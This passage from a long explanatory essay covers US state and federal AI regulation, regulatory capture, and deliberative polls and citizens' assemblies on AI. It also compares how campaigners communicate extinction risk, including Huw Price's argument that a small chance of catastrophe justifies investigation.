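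Much of the accord resembles SB 315 without the fines. Start-ups don't have to sign it, so it can't keep them out of the market. It may weaken the case for a mandatory law if politicians decide that the companies are already doing enough, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the approach "self-policing". The signatories might answer that the accord brought in outside evaluation before Illinois, where audits don't begin until 2028.

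In October the administration also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027. Until then it is unclear whether the accord is a substitute for legislation or a step towards it.

### Which kind of capture fits?

Most of the evidence suggests a move towards weaker rules. The largest developers opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the state bills. New York cut its fines by 90% before its law took effect, and OpenAI sought protection from liability in Illinois. The White House accord is not legally binding. If leading companies had been using fear to obtain expensive rules, some of these changes should have made the rules stricter.

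The Illinois audit requirement was an exception, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. It is the best evidence for the theory that leading developers want rules that burden others, but it applies only to large companies. It is more likely to hurt other large developers that have prepared less, or a fast-growing challenger that reaches $500 million in revenue and has to pay for all its compliance at once.

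Weak rules aren't proof of capture either. Newsom may have sincerely thought SB 1047 was badly designed, and many people with no stake in OpenAI agreed with him. Legislators may also have exempted small firms because they took the warnings about capture seriously. Senators were discussing that danger in 2023, and the $500 million threshold addresses it. To show capture, a researcher would need evidence that lawmakers changed a provision because a company asked them to and that the public was worse off as a result. Researchers can read the amendments to these bills but have no public record of most of the conversations that led to them.

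Nobody yet has good measurements of how these laws affect competition. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the Illinois law also takes effect that month, but the frameworks and audits come later. Studies of Europe's privacy law compared thousands of websites and millions of apps before and after it began, but only a small number of companies train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, so one firm's success or failure could hide the effect of a rule.

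One way to look for an effect is to watch developers approaching the $500 million revenue threshold. If the duties are a serious burden, some may delay sales, sell themselves to a larger company or avoid training a model above the computing threshold. Audit fees will also be useful evidence once companies have to pay them, especially if a developer with $600 million in revenue pays about as much as one with $20 billion.

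## Can a detailed argument survive in public debate?

Lawmakers can question experts for hours before deciding which companies an AI law should cover. Most people never get that chance, but since 2023 researchers have given it to a few thousand members of the public. After having time to consider the evidence and discuss it, these people often still wanted control over AI, but with conditions that rarely appear in headlines. People who warn about AI disagree about how to reach the rest of the public.

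### A weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll measures what people think after they have studied a subject. The organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population and survey it. Participants then read arguments on each side, talk in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without the discussion, which helps show whether opinions would have changed anyway.

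Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran a large poll of this kind with Stanford University on 28 and 29 October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,545 people in four countries discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, including how human they should seem. Software ran the video discussions, prompted quiet participants to speak and stepped in when people were rude.

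| Country | Thought AI has a positive impact: before | After | Had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Participants in every country became more positive about AI, but they also noticed more of its faults. Agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, and by 3 or 4 points in Brazil and Germany. People became less convinced that chatbots would stop students from thinking critically, and this belief fell most in Brazil, by 7.1 points. Many seem to have learned about a specific fault while becoming more doubtful of a broad fear.

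The discussion also generally brought the views of people who used chatbots and people who didn't closer together. But *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites some studies in which deliberation reduced polarisation and others in which it increased it, depending on who was in the group and how the discussion worked. Meta's participants had not chosen each other, and they heard from competing experts. A group of friends who are all worried about AI has neither advantage, and in the retelling simulation such a group turned even a neutral message into an alarming one.

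The table compares participants' answers with their own earlier ones, not with those of the 1,108 people in the control group. More participants had also tried a chatbot by the second survey, so using one may have improved their opinions as much as the discussion did. Meta develops AI and chose the countries, although an outside committee checked the briefing papers. Fewer than one in ten of the 16,344 people first interviewed took part. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and education, but this cannot fully correct for other differences between people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots and those who are not.

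### Do people still want control afterwards?

In the exercises held since then, people's demands for control became more specific once they heard a fuller version of the argument. The demands should have weakened if people made them only because they had heard a crude version.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. This is close to the careful argument's points about use and precautions. The result also suits the companies involved, which included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, because an approval button costs them far less than a ban. The lab's announcement gives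 no figures for how much opinion moved.

A Swiss assembly dealt more directly with the question of who should be in charge. *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, from the EPFL AI Center at the technical university in Lausanne, describes how 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland wrote 20 proposals, without using AI, on matters such as privacy, transparency and human control. In their report, which the center published, the residents used the phrase "AI, good servant, bad master", asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, and urged people not to think of AI as human.

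The phrase is about as short as "AI is dangerous and someone must control it", but it keeps more of the argument, including the points that AI is useful and that the danger depends on its role. It also leaves open who should hold the authority.

Other groups raised the danger of concentrated power. In September 2024, 40 members of the public discussed AI with specialists at workshops in Liverpool and Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge, they wanted laws to guard against technology companies' influence over public services, and independent regulators that included ordinary people. The People's Panel on AI, a British group, wanted both a powerful authority and a check on authority. Its first recommendation was a global governing body for AI, and its second was a British system with citizens "at the heart of decision making" (Connected by Data, 2024).

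Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) comes from a group that studied AI risks for five weeks. Its members agreed on precautions for data centres and on labels to show people when they are dealing with AI. They did not agree about open models, or "open weights", which some members favoured as a way to decentralise control. People who join a project with that name are probably more worried about the world's future than most, yet some of them considered that a precaution might give a few companies more power.

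Assemblies this small can't change what millions of people think, because everyone else hears about their conclusions second-hand. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) asks whether automated discussion could spread the benefits more widely. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that participants in a gathering of experts and interest groups recommended that the UK set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. That would give the public a continuing voice in decisions, though most people would still never take part in the assembly.

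### When the subject is extinction

Most of these discussions were about chatbots, agents and public services. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another, held in October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered that state's AI law. They talked about software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, which is a very different subject from an AI system that nobody can stop.

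The nearest thing to a deliberation on loss of control is the Harvard book talk, an hour of argument that included objections. Kestin and Soares found that newcomers and experts gave similar estimates of the risk of extinction beforehand. The talk led newcomers to raise their estimates but not experts, so that afterwards people who had known less about the subject tended to give higher ones.

Hearing the argument also moved the audience further from most AI researchers, raising its average estimate from 50.5% to 56.9%. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, the average was 16.2% and the median 5%. The Harvard question's assumption of largely unimpeded development probably raised the answers, and AI improved a great deal between the two surveys. Even so, hearing the argument at length clearly doesn't guarantee that newcomers will reach estimates similar to those of specialists.

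Specialists' views are hard to change in either direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study in which AI experts read short texts about AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The experts liked an extract by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best. After the readings, their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. They may have been stubborn or already familiar with the arguments.

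A better test would have a random sample of people spend a weekend considering the risk of losing control of AI, with equal time for a speaker from each side, and compare them with a control group. This would show whether people who have heard both sides keep in mind that the probability of losing control is disputed.

### Admitting doubt and answering objections

Campaigners may leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in 2020, in five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Some people saw a figure on its own, while others saw it with a numerical range or a sentence saying that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed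 in words rather than numbers.

This suggests that a warning with a range of probabilities might lose less trust than one full of "might" and "could". But the experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, which have a true value that statisticians can estimate. The probability of an AI disaster is a forecast, and experts' estimates run from almost zero to almost certain. A range that wide might damage trust much more.

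Campaigners can also include or leave out objections to their case. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled 107 studies of persuasive messages. Messages that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that left it unanswered were slightly less so. Both differences were equivalent to correlations below 0.1. Someone who warns that AI is dangerous might therefore be more persuasive if she mentions that rules can favour large firms and proposes a remedy, such as an exemption for small ones. But O'Keefe's result is about persuasion, and people can be persuaded without remembering why.

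Sounding too certain can also damage a speaker's credibility. The forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* gives the example of a campaigner who says that humanity is 99% likely to be doomed "under certain assumptions". Most listeners will decide that he is crazy before they hear the assumptions. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that the assumptions are true, and no danger otherwise. His overall estimate is then 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59%. That is still alarming, but a listener who remembers only "99%" will think he is far more certain of doom than he is.

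### How campaigners think the warning should be made

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president gave the Harvard talk, favours stating the extreme risk plainly. The title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still includes a condition, though no probability. The campaign group ControlAI takes a similar approach. Its web page *Superintelligent AI* opens with the statement that top experts think AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The group calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute calls for the same ban in a statement that quotes its director, Anthony Aguirre, complaining that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether it agrees.

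The best argument for this approach is that it is honest. Someone who believes that extinction is likely would mislead people by talking only about electricity bills, and a ban on superintelligence makes little sense to anyone who hasn't heard the reason for it. Newcomers at Harvard also took the argument seriously. However, extinction came last in both studies of which warnings mobilise people. Plain statements can also overstate the evidence. ControlAI's "on par with" exaggerates in the same way as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 headline did, and it also omits the experts who disagree.

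Campaigners who prefer to start with the harms AI is already causing point out that movements need people who are already angry. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by the researchers behind the British trial, lists five things a movement needs: grievances, events that trigger protest, leaders with a story to tell, money and networks, and a political opening. Its examples of grievances come from the 2023 Hollywood strikes over AI scripts and digital copies of actors, and from the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit whom a facial recognition system misidentified. It recommends that campaigners link such cases to warnings of extinction.

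Some of the paper's history is unreliable. It suggests that Williams's arrest led activists to force a ban on facial recognition in San Francisco, but the city passed its ban in 2019, before police arrested him. Its argument that trigger events amplify an existing movement more than they create a new one has held up better, and may help explain why the AI break-ins of 2026 changed opinion so little at first.

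The main objection to starting with nearby harms is that the campaign may end there. This approach may also damage trust. A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots may feel used if she later learns that the organisers mainly wanted her support for limits on superintelligence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* openly states its larger aim, which reduces this risk for its readers but not for people who see only an advertisement.

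Briefing legislators avoids having to shorten the argument for a mass audience. A briefing can cover all six parts, and a legislator who misunderstands one can ask about it, as Senator Hawley in effect did when Gary Marcus corrected him. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that it had "a very hard job" separating present problems such as privacy and unemployment from the larger risks of future AI, a distinction few newspaper readers hear put so directly.

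ControlAI briefs legislators privately as well as campaigning in public. Its 2026 Canadian statement calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. Supporters include seven senators, four Conservative MPs and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of his party's MPs. Winning support from parties that rarely agree is an achievement, but signing carries little political risk and doesn't commit a politician to any particular bill or show how much of the argument she remembers. Companies can brief legislators too, usually with more staff and money, so a strategy that relies on quiet meetings operates under the conditions in which Culpepper found that business does best.

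Others worry most about polarisation. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* argues that people adopt the beliefs of those around them because agreement brings social rewards, and then find it easier to think of arguments for their own side. Once this happens along party lines, better evidence will do little to change minds. The post still supports campaigning, but recommends that campaigners listen, show respect and give people time. In its example, a forceful conversation with a friend who had worked at DeepMind went badly, but a gentler one revealed that the disagreement was mainly about timing. The friend thought very advanced AI was 30 years away, if it ever came.

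The climate debate gives some support to a stricter version of this worry, which would rule out mass campaigns altogether. But the partisan division over AI has already begun, and politicians will keep talking about AI whether or not campaigners do. Detailed arguments don't seem to cause the division. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found overwhelming support for regulation in both parties in July 2025, among people who had read arguments on each side. Most of the partisan gap appeared in polls after that, so the survey would be worth repeating.

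No experiment has compared these strategies directly. A briefing probably keeps the most detail, and talking about nearby harms probably draws the most people, so the choice depends partly on whether a campaign needs people to understand the argument or needs more supporters. A group can also combine the strategies, though it would do well to give legislators and the public the same account.

### An assembly for the world

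One proposal is to let the public decide the question instead of trying to persuade it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026), writing with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, calls for a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt. If all the hunters work together, they catch a stag, which feeds everyone for days, but if one leaves to catch a hare for himself, the stag escapes.

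Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to each of two hunters and a hare is worth 3. Each should stay only if he thinks the other is more than 75% likely to stay, because 4 × 0.75 = 3. Both would prefer the stag, but either may leave out of mistrust. Two AI companies or governments might likewise both prefer a slower pace and race anyway. Landemore and Tang argue that the two sides need a way to verify each other's conduct and a witness they both trust. Evaluators chosen by a company, who judge it by limits it set for itself, won't reassure a rival.

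The comparison fails if a country values victory more than a shared slowdown. If racing while the other side waits were worth 5, a country would do better to race however trustworthy its rival was. An assembly would then have to change what governments want as well as what they believe about each other.

### Is a small chance enough?

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has proposed a much shorter argument. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Extinction would be about as bad as a disaster can get, so even a small chance of it justifies a serious investigation. He suggests the title as a phrase that people could remember as easily as "correlation is not causation".

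Price was replying to the 2023 editorial in which Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He objected that the journal's editors could not have had enough expertise to rule out the danger. He thinks the two sides carry different burdens of proof, because wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be much worse than needlessly investigating one. Emergency room doctors similarly examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

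His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned six months earlier that the rubber seals could fail. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first, then gave way under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

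Price then borrows a safety standard for AI from airlines, which make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year. He rounds this to one accident in 10 million flights and treats it as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Andrew Ng's hypothetical chance of extinction within a century happens to be the same, so it would only just be acceptable by Price's standard. The AI researchers' median of 5% is 500,000 times higher. The comparison is loose, because airlines measure risk per flight and nobody has settled what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI.

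Critics can object that nobody has reliable probabilities for AI. Price replies that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people who manage risks often have to work with experts' rough judgements.

A harder objection is Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone can demand our attention by inventing a large enough disaster. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing seven astronauts is an expected loss of 0.00007 lives. A chance of about 1 in 114 trillion of losing 8 billion people gives the same expected loss, and few scientists could rule out even a strange story with that much confidence. Price answers that we should rely on expert judgement about which dangers are credible, and that the estimates for AI are nowhere near tiny. The second reply is stronger because it means his case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, although it does depend on taking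 the experts' estimates seriously.

The argument that disaster may be unlikely but would be bad enough to investigate anyway has roughly two parts, so it is easier to pass on than the six-part one. If each part had a 70% chance of surviving each retelling, both would survive three retellings about 12% of the time, compared with about 0.16% for all six parts of the longer argument. But people would probably drop the first part sooner because it is the reassuring one, which would leave the short version again.

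Price's version leaves out how the disaster might happen and how the danger depends on use. It keeps the dispute between experts and presents it better, as a reason to find out who is right. In a long argument, disagreement can sound like a reason to wait until the experts agree.

Someone deciding whether the government should pay for research and testing is missing little of importance, and would probably make the same decision after hearing all six parts. Price's principle justifies investigating a danger but not any particular response to it, so she can't use it to choose between a licence, a ban and an audit. The principle also applies to the precautions. Even a small chance that a licensing system would give a few companies lasting control over an extremely powerful technology deserves investigation before anyone sets up such a system.
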